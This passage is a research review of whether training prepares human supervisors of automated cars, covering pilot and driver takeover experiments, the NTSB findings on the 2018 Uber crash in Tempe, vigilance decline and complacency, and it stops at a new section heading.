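An experiment with airline pilots shows that people can perform a drill well and still fail to use it. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams ran the experiment and published it in 2013. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised the results in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

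*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* describes a study in which eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic simulator. They faced a stall, low-level wind shear (a sudden change of wind) and an engine failure on take-off. When these emergencies took the form the pilots knew from training, all eighteen responded correctly every time. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies were presented in ways they had not met in training. They also responded more slowly when an event surprised them.

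These pilots had practised the procedures and could carry them out, so a simple lack of practice cannot explain their errors. The results fit the theories about similarity, recognition and surprise much better, but the experiment cannot distinguish between those three because the new versions both looked different and came unexpectedly. Among the researchers, Geven said that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, while Williams stressed how hard it is to stay calm. The narrative review suggests startle as another possible explanation, but the researchers took no physiological measurements that could have tested it.

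Another study suggests that such errors can happen without startle. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au tested 16 Boeing 737 pilots on checklist steps they are supposed to know by heart.

In Au's tabletop exercise, which had no cockpit, alarms or danger, the pilots still made mistakes in identifying the failure, choosing the checklist and recalling its steps. Some errors in an emergency may therefore be ordinary forgetting or misidentification that would also happen at a desk.

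Airline pilots and safety drivers both watch automation that usually works, rarely face an emergency, and prepare for one with drills they can see coming. If predictable drills leave even airline pilots unprepared for an unfamiliar version of the emergency they practiced, a safety driver who has braked for a foam block a few times is unlikely to be better prepared.

A pilot at cruising altitude often has minutes to respond and a colleague to consult, whereas a driver may have three seconds and be alone. But the driver's response is usually simpler, and most drivers have braked thousands of times, while pilots rarely perform a stall recovery outside training. The pilots' results are therefore a better guide to whether supervisors will recognise an unfamiliar failure than to whether they will then brake properly.

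### Which explanations researchers have tested on vehicle supervisors

Takeover experiments have measured several effects that the theories predict, but most have not tested the theories against each other. For example, drivers are one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This could be because they have practiced, as Anderson's theory holds, or because they expect another request, as the surprise explanation holds. In the few studies where drivers could anticipate the request, they were about half a second faster, so expectation may account for a good part of the gain. This is only a rough guess, because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

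Evidence that practised drivers act without deliberating is weaker. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors into real traffic jams in November 2024 and asked them to think aloud. They sat in the back of a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it. They received 88 takeover requests, 34 of them urgent, and one theme in their comments was that taking over felt like an immediate reflex. That fits Anderson's procedural knowledge and Rasmussen's skill level. But the assessors took over by pressing two buttons, and the study did not measure whether they would have braked in time. The researchers also used a language model to draw the themes from the transcripts.

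The Chinese safety drivers' accounts fit almost all of the theories, so we can't use them to tell which is right. A driver who handles low obstacles better after being startled by one may have learned a procedure, learned to recognise a pattern, or simply come to expect such obstacles more. When we apply Rasmussen's levels, Klein's recognition, and Baldwin and Ford's principle of similarity to vehicle supervisors, we are therefore mostly inferring from plants, fires and other workplaces.

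An experiment could separate some of the explanations. Researchers could give one group of supervisors a lecture on missed obstacles and another group practice in braking for them, then test both with a silent failure in a simulator. They would tell half of each group beforehand that the car was going to miss something in the next minute. If the lecture group braked late even after this warning, surprise could not be the main cause, and lack of practice would be a better explanation. If the warning removed the difference between the groups, the lecture would have taught supervisors enough, but they would not have expected to need it. The researchers could then repeat the test with an obstacle that neither group had seen. If the practised group lost its advantage, it would have learned to brake for one kind of obstacle without learning to recognise others.

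## Does teaching people a system's limits change what they do?

Most training for supervisors gives them information, such as a manual, a video, an online course or a short procedure to memorise. If the theories about practice and recognition are right, such training should help with decisions that leave time to think, and help less when a driver has three seconds to brake. The experiments mostly fit that prediction, but few included an emergency and none tested professional safety drivers.

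### Informed drivers who still got it wrong

In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether knowing about a partly automated (Level 2) car helps people decide when to take control of it. They gave drivers information like that in an owner's manual, including what the system could and could not do, then recorded their decisions and reasons in a simulator. According to Zhang, Kim and Brennan's 2025 review of training studies, *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, the information did not help the drivers decide.

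One likely reason is that manuals describe limits in general terms. A driver may know that lane centring needs clear markings and still be unsure whether the worn lines ahead are clear enough. She can leave the automation on where it will fail, or take over where it would have worked.

A 2018 test-track study is more troubling, because some drivers crashed into an object they were looking at. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a car with highly reliable automation. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the driver had to avoid. The researchers explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed.

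Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. After watching the car handle everything for half an hour, they had reason to wait for it to deal with the object too. The crashes show that a driver can know the limits, look at the hazard and still not brake. The instructions may still have prevented some crashes.

### Deciding when to switch the automation on

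Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, got a better result with a less urgent decision. They tested whether drivers would switch on the automation only where it was safe. Their simulated car could do all the driving in very good conditions but needed some monitoring in middling ones. They call it Level 4, although a driver who has to do any monitoring has a role closer to Level 2.

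The researchers divided 45 British drivers into three groups of 15. One group heard only a short spoken description of the car. Another read a nine-page owner's manual, which took most of them about 15 minutes. The third took an online course of about 45 minutes, in which they watched 20 clips of road scenes, judged whether the automation would work in each and received written feedback. The course also taught them an acronym, RUDPA, for the steps of switching the automation on: recognise, understand, decide, prepare and act.

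All the drivers then drove through five motorway scenes in the simulator. In each, the car announced that automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to switch it on or decide to keep driving manually. Two scenes were safe for automation. The other three had potholes, debris or glare, which the training had listed as unsafe.

Untrained drivers made the right choice in 57 percent of scenes, compared with 73 percent for those who had read the manual and 76 percent for those who had taken the course. Compared with no training, the effect sizes were about r = 0.56 for the manual and 0.64 for the course (calculated from the published test statistics; 0.5 usually counts as large). The two trained groups did not differ significantly from each other.

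The gain came almost entirely from one scene:

| Drivers who wrongly switched the automation on | No training | Manual | Online course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Debris | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Potholes | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Several untrained drivers reasoned that if they could see through the glare, the car could too. Training corrected that belief, and drivers did not have to search for the glare because it lasted throughout the scene.

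The results were different for the potholes, where training seems to have changed what drivers did once they had registered the damaged surface, but not to have made them more likely to register it. When Merriman and colleagues asked the drivers to explain their choices, nine untrained drivers mentioned the surface, but only two of them had left the automation off. Six of the manual readers mentioned it, and five of those had left the automation off. In the online group, all five drivers who mentioned it had left the automation off, while the ten who did not had switched it on. These numbers are small, and the researchers could not tell whether the drivers who didn't mention the potholes had missed them or thought them harmless, so they recommend tracking drivers' eyes to find out.

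Drivers who had taken the course found the decisions less mentally demanding than drivers who had read the manual, and they gave fuller reasons for their choices. Both forms of training improved drivers' knowledge and their handling of a routine decision. The study did not test either form in an emergency, because drivers had two minutes to choose and never had to take over from a failing system.

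### A routine for taking back control

A checklist might help with noticing by showing drivers where to look. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) developed one called CHAT, short for "check, assess, takeover". A driver who receives a takeover request first checks herself, the mirrors, the blind spots and any hazards. She then assesses her position, the road and what she will have to do next before taking the controls.

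The researchers taught the routine in 15 minutes of narrated slides, which also explained the levels of automation and the driver's role at Level 3. In one exercise, learners used an overhead picture of a car surrounded by traffic to work out what its driver should check, and an expert then explained the answer. A comparison group spent 15 minutes with a user manual modelled on Tesla's. The analysis covered 24 experienced drivers, 11 with CHAT training and 13 with the manual.

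All of them practised a takeover on an empty road and then made a longer simulated journey. For about ten minutes the car drove itself on a dual carriageway while they read, used their phones or did whatever else they had planned. The car then gave them 60 seconds to prepare to drive. During that minute another car, visible only in the mirrors, tailgated them.

| Average or count | CHAT | Manual |
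|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks during the handover | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Time from the alert to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time until they had put their other task aside | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes afterwards | 4.3 s | 2.3 s |

These are large differences for 15 minutes of training. But Shaw and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups controlled the car after taking over. The courses had not taught control skills, and the planned handover required little of that kind of skill. The test also closely matched the lesson, since the course taught drivers to check their mirrors and the hazard appeared there. Because the courses differed in format as well as content, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain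 came from the acronym and how much from the narration and the picture exercise.

Trust in automation rose after the drive among drivers who had read the manual, but stayed about the same in the CHAT group. Nothing had gone wrong on the drive, so drivers with no reason to doubt the car may have taken that one trip as proof of its ability.

CHAT suits a handover with plenty of notice. Its users took about nine seconds to put their other task aside, but the slower driver in the 45 mph example has to begin reacting when the obstacle is 3.9 seconds away. If she worked through her checks before braking, the routine would do harm. Shaw and colleagues hope that drivers will eventually follow it automatically, as they do "mirror, signal, manoeuvre". They had not yet tested whether drivers remember it long-term, and the airline pilots in Au's study made mistakes with memorised checklist steps even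 when sitting at a table. The experiment shows that CHAT helped drivers notice more during a routine handover, but it does not show what they would do in an emergency.

### Higher scores, similar decisions

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity. Each experiment had 60 participants, who learned about three features: adaptive cruise control, a lane-keeping assistant that steers the car back when it drifts, and a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with continuous steering. A different team wrote the takeover-time meta-analysis.

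In the first experiment, every driver watched a video about the features and their limits. Twenty drivers got only the video. Another 20 also learned about overtrust, distraction and other mistakes drivers make. The last 20 received corrections to a knowledge test they had taken before the video and discussed their errors with the experimenter.

Knowledge rose in all three groups. On cruise control, the group that received corrections gained 29 percentage points, compared with 12 for the group with the video alone and 11 for the group with the added lesson on drivers' mistakes. Some of that lead may be an artefact, because the researchers reused the same questions after the training and had already given this group the answers. The group also had the most room to improve, since it started with the lowest score, 62 percent.

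The participants then took nine simulated drives of up to two minutes each. The researchers asked them to switch a feature off when they thought it had reached one of its limits. Drivers in all three groups made the right decision about 70 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. The type of limit mattered far more than the type of training. In heavy traffic with cruise control on, 98 percent decided correctly, but only 43 percent did in a dark tunnel.

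A decision scored as correct could still come very late. In heavy traffic, drivers took an average of 19.5 seconds to switch off the cruise control after the traffic came into view. They could wait that long because the researchers had programmed every feature to keep working past its stated limits. That programming also makes the wrong decisions hard to interpret. A few participants explained afterwards that they had left a feature on because they saw nothing go wrong. A driver who left cruise control on in the tunnel and watched the road closely also got no credit, although that can be a reasonable way to supervise it.

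The only benefit to driving itself was steadier steering. For drivers who had learned about overtrust and distraction, the standard deviation of lane position was about 36 centimetres, compared with 42 for the video-only group and 45 for the group with corrections. Only the difference from the group with corrections was clearly significant in that analysis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lesson made these drivers more cautious.

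In the second experiment, another 60 drivers learned either from a video or in a real car on a test track. In each group, half watched a demonstration and half took a more active part, by answering questions about clips or by driving the car themselves. Training in the car raised knowledge more than video did, but the share of correct decisions in the simulator was again similar, at 67 to 71 percent in all four groups.

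Zhang and colleagues saw hints that training in the car helped most in situations like those on the track, which had a sharp curve and a work zone. Their counts only partly support this. In a sharp curve with the Level 2 system, 29 of the 30 drivers trained in the car decided correctly, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. But the two groups did about equally well in a sharp curve with cruise control (18 and 19 correct) and in the work zone (18 and 17).

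The crashes are better evidence about emergencies than the decision scores are. Twelve of the 60 drivers crashed in the sharp curve with cruise control on, although all 60 had learned earlier in the same session that it could not be relied on in sharp curves. The researchers attribute most of these crashes to drivers not anticipating the curve or relying on the cruise control to slow down enough for it.

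One drive also included a real failure, in which the cruise control did not keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, which could stop suddenly. Fifty-four of the 60 drivers responded correctly, but there were eight collisions, so at least two drivers must have responded correctly and still crashed, presumably because they responded too late.

In both experiments, the forms of training differed in their effects on what people knew but led to much the same decisions, although groups of 15 or 20 are too small to rule out modest differences. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so they cannot show whether training of any kind improved decisions.

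Other studies in the same review had more encouraging results. Forster and colleagues (2019) found that both a manual and an interactive tutorial improved knowledge and performance with Level 2 and 3 systems, though they measured performance by subjective ratings. Singer and Jenness (2020) found that people used a Level 2 system better after instruction in the car than after a manual or video. Zahabi and colleagues (2020, 2021) found that video training helped women more and simulator training helped men more. Nobody seems to have explained this difference convincingly, but it is a reason not to expect one format to suit everyone.

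### Whether drivers take the training at all

In most of these experiments, researchers set aside time for training and watched people complete it, but private owners have no such supervision. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, a second AAA Foundation report (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025), cites a survey of early buyers of Level 2 systems in which fewer than half had consulted the owner's manual about them.

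The team therefore tested which training people would choose to use. Participants drove an electric Ford, which they believed was a prototype, along a 107-mile route and used its Level 2 system. Nobody told them to use the training materials. They all had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the way.

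Drivers were significantly more likely to report using the interactive lessons than the video or flip-book. More than 80 percent of those offered the lessons completed most or all of them, and most appeared to pay attention. Greatbatch and colleagues did not test whether the lessons improved knowledge or driving. They also chose a quiet route and placed each lesson where they judged it safe, and a manufacturer would find it much harder to do this for every road.

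Their review of earlier research does give some reason to expect a benefit. In 2019, Manser and colleagues compared a manual, an expert demonstration and a multimedia presentation for Level 2 systems, and found that such training improved how drivers scanned the road. Carney and colleagues found in 2022 that after six months of using such a system, drivers still understood it less well than people who had received brief formal instruction. Brief instruction can therefore improve drivers' knowledge even if it does little for their reactions.

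### Teach the limits or the responsibility?

Researchers also disagree about whether a short course should list the conditions in which the automation may fail or teach that the driver is always responsible and must be ready to act whatever the cause.

Lists of a system's limits are long and never complete. The manual that Shaw and colleagues gave their comparison group warned of fog, snow, narrow roads, a misaligned bumper, a bike rack, thick paint and interference from other ultrasonic equipment, and then added that there could be other situations. A driver is unlikely to remember all of this, and one who does may feel safe whenever nothing on the list applies.

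DeGuzman and Donmez compared training about the driver's responsibilities with training about the system's limits in a 2022 study, *Drivers Don't Need to Learn All ADAS Limitations* (ADAS: advanced driver assistance systems). As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the responsibility training worked as well as the limits training, both for knowledge and for encouraging people to intend to rely on the system appropriately. But participants responded to videos rather than driving, so the study can't show that either group would have braked in time.

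The steadier steering in the first AAA experiment offers some further support for teaching responsibility. But that group learned about the system's limits as well as drivers' mistakes, so the result does not show that teaching responsibility can replace teaching the limits. CHAT also covered both, stressing the driver's role and including slides on the limits of Level 3 systems. The AAA lesson warned against overtrust but did not lower trust, which averaged 59.6 on the researchers' scale, compared with 59.7 for drivers who saw only the basic video.

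The best evidence for teaching limits comes from the glare scene. Untrained drivers who switched the automation on there were often trying to be sensible, because they believed the sensors could cope with the glare, or even that the car would see better than they could. A reminder of their responsibility would not have corrected that belief. Merriman and colleagues could not test this directly because they did not include a group that learned only about responsibility.

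Teaching limits and teaching responsibility seem to help with different decisions. Knowing specific limits helps a driver choose where to use the automation and where to hold her foot over the brake. A rule about responsibility covers failures that nobody predicted, but only if it specifies an action, such as braking whenever the car has not slowed by a certain point, rather than just stating that she is responsible. Victor and colleagues gave drivers instructions about both limits and responsibility, and more than a quarter still crashed.

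### Why the results differ

The table sorts the main experiments by whether drivers knew the limits, noticed the problem and acted on it.

| Study and task | Knowing | Noticing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boelhouwer and colleagues: when to take over, Level 2 simulator | Taught limits from manual-style text | No separate result | Takeover decisions no better |
| Victor and colleagues: sudden obstacle on a test track | Instructed on limits and duty | Eyes on the obstacle | 21 of 76 crashed |
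| Merriman and colleagues: when to switch on, simulator | Fuller reasons after the online course | Not measured directly | Fewer unsafe activations, mainly in glare |
| Shaw and colleagues: planned handover, Level 3 simulator | Not tested | More mirror checks; more drivers saw the tailgater | Car control no different |
| Zhang and colleagues: when to switch off, simulator, up to Level 2 | Improved with all training | Not measured separately | Decisions similar whatever the training |
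| DeGuzman and Donmez: responses to videos | Both kinds of content worked equally well | Not measured | Intentions only; no driving |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in their tasks. A driver deciding whether to switch automation on is already driving and can safely delay the decision, so she has time to recall and use facts from a manual. A driver whose car is failing to brake doesn't have that time, so the success in Merriman's study is compatible with the crashes in Victor's.

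The kind of failure matters too. Shaw's drivers received an alert and a minute's notice, so they knew they had to act, and they knew from the checklist what to do. Victor's drivers had to realise for themselves that the automation was not going to respond. Most of the limits in the AAA simulator drives fell between these cases. Drivers could see the condition, but the car kept working, so they had little reason to act apart from what they had learned. Heavy traffic may have prompted them because it looks dangerous to any driver, but a dark tunnel looks ordinary unless the driver remembers that it may affect the cruise control.

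The favourable results probably overstate how much training helps on the job, because participants were tested soon after it, while a safety driver may go months between learning about a fault and encountering it. Merriman's drivers had only a short break and a practice drive between their training and the simulator test. Shaw's whole session took about an hour, and the AAA participants also trained and drove on the same day. All of them had just been thinking about automation, and many of the tests involved the kind of decision they had learned about. Victor's drivers had also received their instructions recently, but they then spent half an hour watching the automation work, which gave them time to stop expecting a failure.

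## Can training keep a supervisor attentive?

The drivers who crashed on Victor's test track were looking at the obstacle, but a supervisor may also be looking away when a hazard appears. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber safety driver looked down at the centre console for about five seconds and looked up only about a second before her test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The driver had completed a three-week course that included practice with pedestrians crossing where there was no crosswalk, but she could not use that training while she was not watching the road.

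The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB described the automation as intended to be Level 4.

### Uber's course

Recruits spent three days on company policies and procedures and two days getting used to the car. In the second week they trained on a closed track and on the road. On the track, motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. Recruits learned to scan for people crossing, including jaywalkers. They also learned the system's limits, and had to pass a written test and a driving test before moving on. In the final stage, a mentor coached them on the public roads where they would work and decided whether they were ready.

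Uber required its drivers to "hover" whenever the automation was driving, with their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The company told investigators that this rule was meant to keep drivers vigilant as well as to speed up takeovers.

The course also covered Uber's ban on using a phone at the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the ban, and drivers could be fired for breaking it.

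The safety driver finished her training in July 2017. By the night of the crash, she had supervised the automation for 152 hours and completed the test route 73 times with it on. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. She and other drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while working. The NTSB concluded that neither her driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash.

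### The last six seconds

The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and had driven itself for the last 19 without a break. It approached the pedestrian at about 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting.

| Seconds before impact | Automation | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
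| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency; suppresses braking for one second without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
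| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not correctly predict where she was going. Uber had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The company had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve hard. It relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

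Records from a video service show that her account streamed a television program for the whole trip. She had put her phone at the bottom of the console, and cabin video shows her looking down there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, including seven times for at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use.

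The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. At 44 mph, it needed about 70 feet to stop under the hardest braking police thought possible there. That left 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, before the driver had to brake. (The NTSB allowed only 1.9 seconds.) The average takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis was also about 2.7 seconds, so an attentive driver who took over in the average time would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian or hit her at less than 10 mph.

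About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the driver that the automation was switching off, and she responded properly, taking control three seconds later. At three seconds per response, she could not have used the alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact, or even one that came 1.2 seconds before, when the software identified the emergency.

### What the crash says about training

The NTSB concluded that the driver probably caused the crash by failing to monitor the road and the automation while distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber because the company assessed risks inadequately, oversaw its drivers ineffectively and had no measures against automation complacency, the tendency to check a system too little because it has usually worked. It attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. Uber's testing division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or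 formal safety plan.

Uber had cameras in its cars but seldom reviewed the video of its drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it used video to identify 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's video before the crash.

She was also alone in the car. When she joined, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the driver and removed someone who might have seen the pedestrian or reminded the driver of her duties.

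The crash shows that a supervisor can train for a particular hazard, pass the tests, meet the same hazard regularly at work and still miss it because she is looking elsewhere. It does not show that the course was bad, because other drivers who took it may have braked for many jaywalkers, and nobody compared them with drivers who had trained differently.

Why she was watching television is also unclear. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also described her longest glance as deliberate. She may have trusted the car, been bored or expected that nobody would check. Video from her first months of work could have helped distinguish these explanations. Complacency would be more likely if her glances had grown longer as she got used to the car, while poor oversight would explain more if she had watched her phone from her first week working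 alone.

### Why attention declines during a drive

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them, and respond more slowly, the longer they watch. This decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, can affect someone who is trying hard to concentrate. A complacent supervisor checks less because checking has come to seem unnecessary. Complacency and the vigilance decrement can occur together but may need different remedies, since a rest might restore a tired supervisor's attention without giving a complacent one any reason to trust the car less.

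The Tempe driver's behaviour does not look like a simple vigilance decrement. Her longest glance at the console lasted 26.5 seconds and came only about 15 minutes after she entered public roads. She crashed on the same stretch of road on the next lap.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton measured the decline in vigilance for *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) by having participants watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Participants detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. So safety drivers who say that supervising takes more attention than driving may be right about the effort but still miss hazards.

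In a second experiment, the team found a decline of up to 21 percent after 40 minutes (reported in Auto Dealer Today's *Study*, 2019). The researchers have since compared automated with manual driving and give their result in the paper's title, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024).

Researchers disagree about why supervisors' attention declines over time. One explanation is that sustained attention uses up mental resources. Another, which *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* examines in a simulator, is that having too little to do also makes people less alert. Supervisors need rest and fewer extra tasks if effort is the cause, but a suitable extra task might help them if the cause is monotony.

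It is not clear how well such experiments represent real driving. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic laboratory tasks used to demonstrate the vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving. They also found major differences between simulator and on-road experiments. A supervisor on a busy city street has more to look at than a participant on a quiet simulated road, so her attention might decline more slowly. But she also meets serious failures far less often than participants can be shown staged hazards, which could make her attention decline faster.

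The 2018 and 2019 experiments measured how attention declines over a drive. They did not test whether a course could prevent it.

### Does practice cure complacency?

The best-known case against relying on training is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of studies of people working with automated systems. Parasuraman and Manzey made two separate claims, though people sometimes cite the review as showing that neither practice nor instruction removes complacency.

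Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and wrote that it "cannot be overcome with simple practice". They also described automation bias, in which people rely too much on an imperfect decision aid. People may miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, or do something wrong because the aid recommended it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but they did not make the same claim about complacency.

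The conclusion about practice makes sense for supervisors, because each uneventful hour with a reliable car gives the driver another reason to think she doesn't need to watch it closely. According to the NTSB's account of the research, people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails, so a company could make its drivers more complacent by improving its software.

But the claim covers only "simple" practice, so other kinds, such as exposing trainees to failures, might still work. "Cannot" is also too strong, because the studies reviewed tested only certain kinds of practice on certain tasks. The review covered automation in general, so it does not show what a course designed for safety drivers could do.

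Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs when people have other tasks competing for their attention. In Tempe, the driver had chosen one competing task, her phone, and Uber had given her another, the tablet. A company can remove a task it has assigned by changing the job, whatever its training course teaches.

### Alternatives to training

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed influential research on keeping people attentive to automation. About half of the studies recommended measures from a group that includes training and selecting people, conditioning and game-like rewards. Around 70 percent or more recommended designs that support people's thinking, and a similar share recommended making better use of information about the task and surroundings. Fewer than 5 percent recommended avoiding the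 supervisory role altogether. These figures count recommendations and don't measure how well they work.

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The system targets long glances, which are more dangerous than short ones even when they add up to the same amount of time. Suppose one driver repeatedly looks away for five seconds and then at the road for ten, while another looks away for one second and then at the road for two. Both look away a third of the time. If a hazard has to be noticed within two seconds, the first driver will be looking away for that whole time in 20 percent of cases, while the second will always look at the road at least once.

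In Tempe, a chime three seconds into the driver's final glance away from the road would have left her three seconds to respond, about as long as she had taken earlier in the trip. Monitoring would probably have helped more on previous shifts, when reports of her long glances could have led Uber to retrain or remove her.

Eye-tracking cameras also have limits. The 21 drivers who crashed in Victor's study were looking at the obstacle, so a camera would not have detected a problem.

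Owners have often had weaker monitoring than this. When Cabrall and colleagues examined Level 2 systems from seven manufacturers in about 2017, only Cadillac's used a camera facing the driver. The most common method was to check steering or lane position, which does not show where the driver is looking. Tesla's system took 37 seconds from first warning to last, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about 740 metres.

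Uber also went back to two people per car. The one in the passenger seat took over the tablet and helped watch the road. This leaves the driver with fewer competing tasks and makes it harder to watch television unnoticed. But the second person also has to look down to enter notes, and each may count on the other to be watching. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so two people can make the same mistake. The NTSB thought that the second person and the cameras together began to address the problem, but it had no measurements of how many more hazards two people catch.

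Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but they may not keep a supervisor attentive, because hazard detection in the Greenlee experiments fell within 40 minutes. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half. It later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The Tempe driver crashed after 39 minutes on public roads, so the new limits would not have taken her out of the seat in time. Two people could swap seats every half hour, though none of these studies tested whether that would restore their attention.

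A company can also have the supervisor drive manually from time to time. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, periodically returning control to the operator is an established way to prevent complacency. On the road, the company would lose some testing time.

An alert can help a distracted driver if it comes early enough. *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people did visual tasks of different lengths, then viewed a road scene and pressed a button if they saw a hazard. People who had looked away for longer detected imminent hazards just as often and as fast. The researchers suggest that an imminent hazard straight ahead attracts attention automatically. But pressing a button is easier than braking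 or steering, and the driver still has to look up in time.

A car's automation cannot warn of a danger it has not registered. A separate safety system might, and the Volvo that Uber had modified came with one. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before it. Without the driver's help, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of her path and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

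After the crash, Uber solved the technical conflicts and kept the Volvo system on. It also removed the one-second delay. It extended the course to include at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, with lessons on distraction and fatigue, and introduced annual recertification. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Because Uber changed so many things at once, no one could tell from its later safety record how much the new training contributed.

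### What crash records can reveal

Crash records are a poor way to find out whether supervisors are paying attention. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and two were vandalism. In the remaining two, the test car hit a bent post in one and a parked car in the other, after the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. These records gave little reason to suspect that drivers were using their phones, but Uber's occasional video checks had already caught 18 drivers doing so.

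The same problem applies to newer robotaxis. Companies in the United States must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, including crashes of robotaxis that ran with safety monitors aboard in 2025 and 2026. But a crash count does not include the errors that monitors caught. Suppose one company's cars make 100 errors that would each cause a reportable crash, and its monitors catch 95, while another's make 20 and its monitors catch 15. Both companies report five crashes, although the first company's monitors caught 95 percent of the errors and the second's only 75 percent.

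A low catch rate would not prove that training had failed, since the monitors might have been tired or alone, or might have lacked controls that let them act in time. To identify a training failure, investigators would need to know what each monitor had learned, where they were looking and how long they had been on shift. They would also need to compare monitors who had taken different courses but supervised the same software on similar roads.

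## What do supervisors learn from experience, and what do they get wrong?

By the night of the Tempe crash, the safety driver had completed the test route 73 times with the automation on. Repeating a route that often teaches a supervisor a lot about what the car does on every lap, but very little about an error it makes once in several hundred laps.

Private owners depend on experience even more than safety drivers do, because they start with so little training. Le Page, Millar and colleagues, in *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety*, surveyed 1,018 American vehicle owners in June 2020. Asked how they had learned about their car's assistance features, 37.9 percent said by trying them out and 37.4 percent by reading the manual. Only 7.7 percent had taken a driving course. (People could give more than one answer.)

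### How use changes a mental model

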